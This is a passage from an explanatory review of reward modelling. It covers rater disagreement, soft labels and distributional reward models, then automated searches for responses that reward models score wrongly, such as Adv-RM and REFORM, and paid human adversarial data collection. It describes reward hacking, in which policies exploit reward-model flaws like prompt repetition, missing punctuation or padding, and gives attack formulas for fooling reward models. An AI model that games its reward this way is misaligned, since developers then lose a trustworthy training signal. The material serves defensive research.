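| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
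| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 2.01 |

Training on the five votes as five separate examples has the same effect, since their average loss is the second formula.

Five votes, however, are a poor estimate of what a population prefers. If people are evenly divided, five raters will split three to two, in one direction or the other, 62.5% of the time. Even if 80% of people prefer A, the vote will still be three to two for A about 20% of the time. The standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with a hundred. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection in which many raters judge the safety of each chatbot conversation. It records the raters' demographics and stores their votes as distributions so that researchers can compare ways of combining them. Such collections are rare. Jha notes that in PRISM, another well-known preference dataset, no two people rated the same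 conversation.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people really disagree, the correct training target is the distribution of their votes. The measured benefits are less consistent than this implies. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or soft labels, which keep the distribution of votes. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), while soft labels gave higher accuracy on PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%), with better-calibrated probabilities. The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning, where the policy trained with the majority-label model soon began reward hacking and deteriorated.

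Studies of text classifiers are just as mixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with an unstated premise, soft labels helped the classifier find 70.6% of the most disputed cases, up from 60.8%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found no significant gain on contested posts in a hate-speech dataset. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones.

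### Reward models that predict a spread

A soft label records that people split, but a single score can represent this only by narrowing the gap. A gap of 0.41 could mean that two responses are about equally good and nobody cares much. It could also mean that 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. To distinguish these cases, some reward models output two numbers for each response, a mean r and a standard deviation s. The model treats each rater's opinion of the response as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

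P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Fang and colleagues prove that preference pairs alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, as in an ordinary reward model, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. A mean gap of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1 gives a 60% preference for A, as does a gap of 3.6 with both at 10. Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any prediction. A developer therefore can't use such a model to tell which prompts divide people most.

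Their remedy is to add labels for single responses, which they call anchors. Each anchor label records whether a response's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, and two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ are enough. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles of the probabilities of passing each threshold, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. A response that passes them 98% and 50% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 1.

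In the MultiPref experiment, one version of the anchored model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, against 73.2% for the same design without anchors. That version scored 58.2% on PPE-P, still below the plain soft-label model. The anchored models kept working throughout reinforcement learning, while the unanchored one deteriorated quickly. Best-of-n selection gave better gold scores when it ranked responses by a low quantile, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of s from r.

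These gains may not come from modelling human disagreement. An existing reward model or DeepSeek judges, rather than human voters, produced the anchor labels, and none of the comparison models received these labels. Part of the improvement could come from copying a stronger scorer, which would also mean copying its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with a mean and a spread, but used the strength of each rater's preference. A difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These fixed cut-offs also remove the freedom to rescale. The model identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as an ordinary reward model at picking the preferred response. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of the five possible ratings scored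 higher, at 0.648. One likely reason is that repeated ratings of the same response often form clusters or opposite camps, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, a normal distribution peaks at 3, which nobody gave.

Training can also lower the reward when raters disagree, just as it can when the models in an ensemble disagree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measured the two kinds of uncertainty separately and reduced the reward when either was high. Reward hacking fell by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators. The method also assumes that reward errors grow with rater disagreement, but most raters may agree in liking the lists and padding that ensembles overrate.

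### How well experts agree

Using experts as raters doesn't guarantee agreement on hard questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses about mental health on eight factors. They used a shared rubric with five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their use of it. The intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual threshold of 0.40 for fair reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

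Agreement was lowest on whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter rater said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that more training for the raters could not resolve such differences without making one expert give up a defensible view.

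Their figures probably overstate how much raters would disagree on preference pairs. This type of ICC counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a rater who marks everything a point lower than another still chooses the same winner in every pair. Using pairs would not solve the problem for the factor above, though, because the strict psychiatrist would have called about 85% of randomly drawn pairs a tie.

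Other clinicians agreed much more on similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, with 74.7% of the ratings unanimous and 25.1% split two to one. They filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when needed. All of them worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and received feedback during the study, so they may also have shared more assumptions than three independent psychiatrists would. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the benchmark, says that narrower questions and a flow structure helped LLM judges reach similar agreement with clinicians. Such a form still depends on a value judgement, which its writer makes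 once, before the rating starts.

In other fields, agreement depends more on what raters are asked than on their qualifications. Human raters agreed 99.8% of the time in *MKA* (2026), which filtered its criteria for professional tasks to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements. But in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals who compared whole pieces of work from their own occupation agreed only 71% of the time, although they spent over an hour on each comparison on average. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a tax-law background fully agreed on just 3 of 20 statements.

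Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, where 186 physicians judged whether responses met written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing a few unusual raters would change little. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the prompt was clear but the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. This favours rewriting prompts over hiring more specialists, but the uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases also had only two graders, too few to distinguish one physician's mistake from an even division of opinion.

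### Contested pairs in the search for errors

Disagreement between human raters is a problem for any search for uncertain pairs. Suppose three reward models all give response A a 50% chance of winning one comparison, but give A chances of 10%, 50% and 90% in another. The average, p, is 50% in both cases, so the total uncertainty p(1 − p) is 0.25 in both, and a rule that uses only the average treats them alike. In the first case, all of the uncertainty is predicted disagreement between people, which more data won't remove. In the second, 0.11 of it comes from disagreement between the models, which more labels could reduce.

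Gleave and Irving suspected that the first kind of uncertainty was often large enough to obscure the second in their summary data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that active learning worked well when it chose examples on which plausible models disagreed about the most likely label. That rule would skip the first comparison and choose the second. The rule still requires an ensemble whose disagreement tracks its errors.

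The near-tie rule of Zhao and Jun has a related weakness. If people are evenly divided over a pair, the true score gap is zero, and no number of labels will show which response is better. A developer who uses the rule therefore needs to cap the number of labels per pair.

Filtering out contested pairs before paying for labels is difficult because models predict human disagreement poorly. The best result from Zhang and colleagues was an AUROC of 0.648, and Borgohain and Mariathas reached only 0.58 from features such as length and wording. Collecting several votes on each selected pair works better, but the threshold has to be strict. For example, a search might return 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are errors by the scorer that nine in ten raters would recognize and 800 divide raters evenly. If the developer collects five votes per pair and keeps every pair with at least four votes on one side,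 about 184 errors remain, along with 300 contested pairs that went one way by chance. Requiring unanimity leaves about 50 contested pairs but only 118 errors, a loss of two fifths of the original 200.

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) offers a cheaper way to keep the information in split votes. Its classifier has a separate output for each annotator, and the method chooses which examples to label using the uncertainty across the whole group. On two datasets, it matched training on all the individual labels while saving up to 70% of the annotation budget. However, it requires each annotator to label many examples. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a classifier with one output per annotator also did worse on contested posts than one trained on majority labels.

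## Automated search for answers a reward model scores wrongly

The methods described so far select existing responses and have people or a judge label them. Ordinary responses resemble the ones the reward model learned from, so few of them expose a serious error. An adversary can instead write new responses. If the way it writes them also determines which response in a pair is better, the developer can train on the pairs without collecting labels.

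Adv-RM (Bukharin et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write bad responses that get high scores. REFORM, introduced by Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, steers an existing language model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to find good responses with low scores as well as bad responses with high ones.

### Training an adversary

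Adv-RM needs two reward models. The target, R₁, is the one the developer wants to fix, and the second, R₂, stands in for human judgement. Bukharin and colleagues first rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They considered rewarding the adversary simply for the gap between the two scores. But a response can produce a large gap even if both models like it, as long as one likes it much more. They therefore subtract a multiple of the second model's score:

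adversary's reward = R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ > T

adversary's reward = R₁ − C, otherwise

The weight λ is 8, 10 or 12, so lowering the second model's score by one point increases the reward as much as raising the target's score by 8 to 12 points. The threshold T is the average score the target gives the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, so the adversary's response has to score higher than an ordinary answer. The constant C ensures that every response below the threshold gets a lower reward than every response above it. Below the threshold, the reward still rises with R₁, so training pushes the adversary towards the threshold.

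The three responses from the earlier ensemble example show what the adversary learns to write. Response A was decent, B was odd, and C was bad but had features that every model rewarded. The table adds a more extreme version of B and a piece of gibberish. It uses the ensemble's first model as the target and its third as the second model, with λ = 10 and T = 0.5, and assumes the scores are already rescaled.

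| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | −8.0 |
| B | 2.4 | −0.8 | 10.4 |
| B, more extreme | 2.4 | −1.8 | 20.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.9 | −17.0 |
| Gibberish | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 less the penalty |

Training moves the adversary towards responses like B. Without the threshold, the gibberish would get a reward of 23.0, more than either version of B, because the second model's score is weighted so heavily. Response C gets a lower reward than A, although C is the worse response and the target badly overrates it. The adversary learns to avoid errors that both models share, which Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

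The adversary starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It writes four responses to each prompt, and training reinforces the ones that receive higher rewards than the others. Bukharin and colleagues collect responses from the whole training run and keep those that score above T and have an R₁ − λR₂ with a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses, and about 2.5% of a normal distribution lies above 1.96.

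If the two models' scores on ordinary responses have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of R₁ − 10R₂ is about 9.2 and the cut-off is about 18.1. Response B scores 10.4 and fails the filter, but its more extreme version scores 20.4 and passes. With λ this large, the filter mostly selects responses that the second model rates near the very bottom and the target model rates above average.

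Each response that passes becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is an ordinary response from the starting policy. To avoid choosing a poor response, Bukharin and colleagues require the target to score it above the policy's average for that prompt. It must also score below the adversary's response, so the target ranks every new pair wrongly. If the unscaled scores are 1.0 for the ordinary response and 2.4 for the adversary's, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the ordinary response a 20% chance of winning, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.80.

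### How often the attacks succeed

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack in a gold-reward experiment. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels, changing only the order of the training data. The adversary generated four responses per prompt, and the one with the highest R₁ − λR₂ was tested. An attack passed the basic test if the target scored it higher than an ordinary response and the gold model did not. The stricter test required the target to score it above average for the prompt and the gold model to score it almost two standard deviations below average. On held-out prompts, every attack passed both tests.

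Other attacks did much worse. TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, passed the basic test on 19% of held-out prompts and the strict test on none. Small changes in wording rarely make a response much worse, so they rarely cause the two models' scores to diverge. Bukharin and colleagues also over-optimised a policy by training it on the target for three times as long as worked best. Only 8% of its outputs passed the basic test and 1% the strict one, even though such a policy is the obvious place to look for scoring errors. Many of the outputs were good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

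Removing parts of Adv-RM lowers its success rate, as the table of invented scores suggests. The full method passed the strict test 93% of the time on training prompts. Without the filter, the rate fell to 73%. With equal weights on the two reward models, it was 16%, because the adversary could earn its reward from responses to which both models gave high but different scores. Without the threshold, it was zero.

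The next targets were three public reward models near the top of a standard leaderboard. The table shows how often the target preferred the attack while the judge preferred the ordinary response. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them. The two language models judged 128 pairs, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the responses swapped places.

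| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Skywork 27B | Over-optimised policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Over-optimised policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
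| Nemotron 340B | Over-optimised policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM's lowest success rate is 24%, with Llama 405B judging attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. Human judges put the rate against the same target at 83%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that language-model judges may underestimate success because the attacks can fool them too. This is especially plausible here because the judge and the target both descend from Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek-R1 seems to overestimate success for TextFooler, with rates two to three times those from human judges. The human success rates are the best guide, although most have standard errors of about five percentage points.

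The adversary found a different flaw in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could give high scores to long text with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B could give them to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so a developer who reuses attacks collected against someone else's reward model should expect to fix few flaws in their own.

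Disagreement between models was a much better guide to quality among the adversary's responses than among ordinary ones. The correlations mentioned earlier, −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversary's, come from the gold-reward experiment and compare R₁ − λR₂ with the gold score. Although the target gave both groups similar scores, disagreement explained almost none of the variation in quality among ordinary responses and about half of it among the adversary's. Part of the difference is statistical, because a correlation tends to grow when the data cover a wider range, and the adversary widens the range on purpose. Reaching those extremes is also the practical reason to use the method. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement during policy training may mostly add noise, while searching for extreme disagreement finds real errors.

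### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used reward models with 8 billion parameters for the retraining experiments. They added about 1,000 attack pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, so they stopped. Further rounds brought almost no gain in the quality of policies trained on the reward model.

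With human preference data, the policy trained on the hardened reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble, and much more stable than with RRM, a strong competing method that adds randomly chosen responses from other prompts. In the gold-reward experiment, hardening raised the highest gold score only a little, and its main benefit was that the score didn't fall much afterwards. The improvement barely shows in accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, where the hardened model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%.

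Policy quality peaked at about 1,000 attack pairs and fell when Bukharin and colleagues added more. They suspect that the attacks are too similar to each other, so the reward model overfits to them. Reinforcement learning concentrates on whatever trick raises its reward, so the second thousand attacks probably repeat much of the first thousand. Wrong labels are a less likely cause, because this test used the gold-reward setting, where nearly all the attacks were worse than the ordinary responses.

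The attack failed after two rounds, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The adversary can succeed only where the target and the second model disagree, and retraining trains the target to match the second model's low scores. The attack could therefore stop succeeding even if every error the two models share remains. In the invented example, two rounds of training might eliminate responses like B and leave C with a score of 2.0.

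The search also takes a lot of compute. Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. With two rounds of Adv-RM, the total was 672. The extra 448 hours equal the time needed to train two adversaries, at 192 hours each, and two more reward models, at 32 hours each. The method uses no human labelling.

### Steering a response token by token

REFORM alters the word choices of a language model that should already write good responses, or of one that should already write bad ones, rather than training an adversary with reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang use a policy aligned with the preference dataset for the good responses and a policy trained on the same dataset with every label reversed for the bad ones.

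At each step, the policy proposes its five most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each of them added. If y is the text so far, v the candidate token, π the good policy and π⁻ the bad one, the rules are:

good response with a low score: pick the v that minimises r(x, y + v) − α log π(v | x, y)

bad response with a high score: pick the v that maximises r(x, y + v) + α log π⁻(v | x, y)

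The weight α determines how strongly the rule favours probable tokens, which keep the text readable. The 2025 preprint has a plus sign in the first rule, which would favour improbable tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang use a minus sign in a later workshop version.

That version illustrates the rule with a request for help building a bomb. The good policy starts to refuse, and the search turns "It's dangerous" into "It's DANGEROUS". With invented numbers and α = 0.5, the choice might look like this:

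| Next token | Score of the text so far | Probability under the policy | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 1.2 | 50% | 1.55 |
| DANGEROUS | −0.9 | 10% | 0.25 |
| purple | −1.5 | 0.1% | 1.95 |

The search picks the capitalised word because it lowers the score a great deal and the policy still gives it a reasonable probability. The word "purple" would lower the score further, but it makes no sense there, so the probability term rules it out. The text is still a refusal and should score higher than a harmful answer, but the reward model now gives it a low score.

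Two shortcuts keep the computation manageable. Pathmanathan and Huang score unfinished sentences, although reward models learn from complete responses and these scores are only a rough guide to the final score. They cite earlier work in which such scores worked well enough. Their code also converts the rewards and the policy's preferences into probabilities, adds them, and draws a token at random from the result, so it doesn't always take the token with the best value.

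Pathmanathan and Huang run the search only on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs the reward model already orders correctly by the widest margin. They chose these pairs because their earlier work had found that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns. The original pairs produce almost no gradient during training, but the new pairs can produce a much larger one. If the search produces a version of the good response that scores one point below the bad one, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.73.

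A final filter keeps an altered good response only if it scores below the original bad one, and an altered bad response only if it scores above the original good one. REFORM then pairs each remaining altered response with the original it was compared with, and trains a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this method to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and to BeaverTails, a safety dataset, which grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases equal two new pairs for each selected pair, which is the maximum. Either nearly every altered response passed the filter or these totals are from before filtering.

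### Robustness to altered responses

As an initial comparison, Pathmanathan and Huang tried two methods that generate responses without using the reward model. One prompted a language model to make random changes, and the other prompted it to change a named attribute such as clarity or length. Both found bad responses with high scores but largely failed to find good responses with low scores. REFORM found both kinds, though its coverage of bad responses was incomplete with five candidate tokens per step. Using ten or more candidates improved coverage but made the text less readable.

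The workshop version adds a second reward model, based on Qwen 2.5 14B, to the original one based on Mistral 7B. The search exploited a weakness to multilingual text in the Qwen model that it did not find in the Mistral model. This is consistent with Adv-RM's attacks transferring weakly between reward models. A developer who lists suspicious attributes in advance would easily miss such a flaw.

To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter the preferred responses in 512 test pairs from each dataset. It made the responses wordier, or it put harmful words in capitals, repeated them or misspelled them. They then measured the share of each reward model's correct rankings that became wrong. The original reward models could be extremely fragile. One scored an answer to a question about the burka at 4.6 and a wordier version at −15.4.

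REFORM made both the Mistral and Qwen reward models more robust on average on both datasets. Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35–45% in the 2026 conference version. The retrained models did slightly worse only on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to establish a real decline.

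The reward model had to be retrained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing BeaverTails reward model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Adding a penalty that kept its internal representations close to the original model's raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

The robustness test has two weaknesses. First, it alters only preferred responses, so it shows whether a good answer keeps its score when it is written badly. It doesn't measure how often a bad answer gets a high score, which is the error that reward hacking depends on. Second, the search tends to produce capitals, misspellings and long-winded text, so the test resembles the new training data.

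The experiments with policies provide some indirect evidence. Pathmanathan and Huang used the reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, to train policies with reinforcement learning, and to label pairs for DPO. With REFORM, the responses were about as readable as without it, and Gemini, a Google model, rated them slightly less harmful. But the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so they can't show whether REFORM delays over-optimisation, as Adv-RM does.

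Individual examples suggest that REFORM corrected some scores that were too low. The score for a factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" rose from −19.6 to 6.1, and the score for sensible advice to an environmental regulator about bribes rose from −11.2 to 9.0. However, the score for advice on robbing a petrol station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8, and the retrained model generally gives very bad answers less negative scores.

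### How the label can be wrong

Neither method uses human judgements of which response is better. Adv-RM instead treats a very low score from the second model as evidence that a response is bad. This fails when the second model scores a good response too low, and the search looks for responses that the second model scores low. When people judged attacks on three public models, those on the two Nemotron models failed 17% and 21% of the time, and many of those failures were presumably pairs in which people didn't think the ordinary response was better. Such a pair would go into the training data with a wrong or meaningless label. It would do more harm than an ordinary mislabelled pair, because the target model ranks the attack higher and training pushes hard to reverse that ranking.

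The choice of second model therefore matters a lot. For two of the public targets, Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-Nemotron 70B, a leading reward model, as the second model. Retraining on its labels partly copies its judgement. In the gold-reward experiment, the second model was no better than the target, but the method still worked because models trained on the same data in a different order make some different mistakes.

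REFORM can find errors that every reward model shares, because it labels each response by the policy that wrote it rather than by comparing reward models. It assumes that the good policy writes only good responses and the bad policy only bad ones, even when the search makes them write strangely. This assumption depends on the policies and on the preference data they learned from, and the examples that Pathmanathan and Huang publish show it failing.

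One prompt is a request for illegal ways to obtain other people's personal data. Both responses in the original pair describe such ways. The bad policy wrote a third description, full of misspellings, and the reward model scored it at 6.0, against 3.4 for the preferred response. REFORM labels this as an error and trains the reward model to reverse the ranking. Both answers in the new pair are harmful, so training on it mainly teaches the reward model that the misspelled one is worse and teaches it nothing about safety.

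Another prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred response suggests glitter or confetti, and the rejected one suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. The good policy wrote a rambling refusal that included invented words, and the reward model scored it at −3.6. REFORM marks this refusal as better than the rejected response. Many people would disagree, and raters often split over refusals even when the text is well written. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether altered responses still belonged to their class, but the check covered only how harmful they were, so an incoherent refusal can pass. They added the altered responses directly to the training data, and suggest that developers could pay for human labels to improve them.

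Adv-RM's new pairs train the reward model to reject nonsense and missing punctuation, while REFORM's train it to accept capitals, typos and broken sentences if the underlying answer is good. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that accepting such text is safe because the starting policy writes clean text and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. This argument holds only while the policy stays close, because a reward model that has learned to overlook broken sentences will do little to stop a policy that begins to write them.

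There are other ways to get a label without a person. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, rely on the edit itself. They make a small change to a response, such as swapping two words, replacing a token or inserting an unrelated sentence, and assume that the change can't improve it. The training loss then includes a penalty whenever the edited version scores higher:

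penalty = w × max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

If an edit raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and if it lowers the score, the penalty is zero. This assumes that the edit doesn't improve the answer. The assumption is almost always right for typos and unrelated sentences, but it is less reliable for replaced words, because changing one date or number can correct a wrong answer.

In mathematics, a reference solution can provide the label. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this approach for reward models that score each step of a solution. A generator tries to write wrong steps that the reward model accepts. An algorithm decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its wording, its numbers and the order of its operations with the reference. The generator earns +1 for a wrong step that fools the reward model, 0 for a wrong step that doesn't, and −1 for a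 correct step. The method needs no second reward model, so it can find errors that several reward models share. But it requires a reference solution, and it could label a valid step as wrong if the step takes a different route from the reference.

Process reward models make many errors that a search can find. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, earned rewards above 0.9 from a process reward model while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Stylistic shortcuts accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

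### Attacks the search did not include

Tamber and colleagues note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their hardened reward models against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against different kinds of edit, then attacked each model in several ways. In three of the attacks, a search edited a rejected response for up to 512 rounds, trying 256 candidates in each round, and succeeded if the result outscored the preferred response. The fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a preferred response and succeeded if the score rose at all.

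| Edits used in training | Typos and word shuffles | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Word swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word shuffles | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

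The combination uses all three kinds of edit and also adds small disturbances to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Training helped most against the attack it used. None of the training methods included word swaps suggested by a language model, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time, although the combination raised the average number of steps it needed from 49 to 83. Some of these successes may not be reward model errors, because hundreds of plausible word changes can turn a rejected response into a better one.

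The partial protection still helped in reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies with an ordinary reward model and with one hardened with the combination. At a KL penalty weight of 0.02, a Gemini judge preferred the hardened model's policy in 46.1% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 39.9%, and the rest were ties. The hardened model's policies also tended to stay closer to their starting point.

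Training data can cover more than the collected attacks if researchers work out what those attacks have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang note that REFORM finds examples of errors but not the reasons for them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for the reasons. From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six features that the model seemed to reward without justification, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Training on data built around such features improved three reward models on two tests of bias and reward hacking, and largely preserved their general accuracy.

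## Paying people to write examples that fool a model

Adv-RM and REFORM label their examples without human judgement, and some of those labels are wrong. A person who writes a misleading example usually knows the right label for it, and other people can check that label. Researchers who build language classifiers have used a method called dynamic adversarial data collection, in which they pay workers to write examples that fool a model, retrain the model on those examples, and ask the workers to fool the new version.

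The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models with only a few hundred million parameters. Current models are far stronger, so the old error rates are a poor guide to how often a worker could fool a reward model today. The effects of pay, label checking and the choice of test are more likely to still apply, because they depend less on the model.

### How a round works

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected examples in three rounds for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, received a passage and one of these three labels, then wrote a statement that fitted the label but that the model might misclassify. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model gave to each label.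 The worker kept trying until the model was wrong, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

One passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly classified this as correct. Two other people checked each statement that had fooled the model by labelling it themselves, and a third broke ties. The writer earned a bonus only if these checkers confirmed the label. After each round, the team trained a new model on the old and new data, including statements that had failed to fool the previous model. From the second round on, a randomly chosen member of an ensemble classified each attempt, so that workers could not rely on the quirks of a single network.

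The table leaves out the third round's news, fiction and other new sources, because only the Wikipedia passages are comparable across rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements the model seemed to get wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Errors that other people confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per confirmed error | 199 | 355 | 337 |

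As the model became harder to fool, checking its apparent errors became more important. People confirmed 62% of them in the first round but only 47% by the third, because the model's real errors had declined faster than the writers' mistakes and ambiguous statements had. Unconfirmed errors were much less useful for training, and in the later rounds a model trained on them alone did no better than chance.

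Training on data from all three rounds and a fact-checking dataset raised one model's accuracy on the first round's test from 47.6% to 73.8%, and on the third round's from 22.1% to 44.4%. Guessing would give 33%. Accuracy on SNLI, an ordinary test of the same task, stayed at 92.6%. But some of the flaws the workers found were specific to the target model. The RoBERTa models they attacked in the second round scored 19.3% on that round's test, while BERT, an older and generally weaker model, scored 32.6% after training on the first round's data.

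In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into an open web platform with four tasks, including hate speech detection. They put the cost of an *Adversarial NLI* example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for a checked example in earlier datasets. In a sentiment task, workers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real product or service review than when they started from scratch.

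Kiela and colleagues also warned that workers might concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses while the model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. They recommended testing on every past round and mixing in ordinary training data. They were less sure how to handle open-ended text, where it is hard to tell whether a worker has fooled the model. A reward model avoids part of this difficulty because it only has to rank responses. A worker could write a poor response that outscores a good one, and people who can't see the scores could judge which is better.

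### Two experiments that seem to conflict

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment with 741 question writers. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions with answers in the text. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third saw no model. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. The first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, which could double their pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

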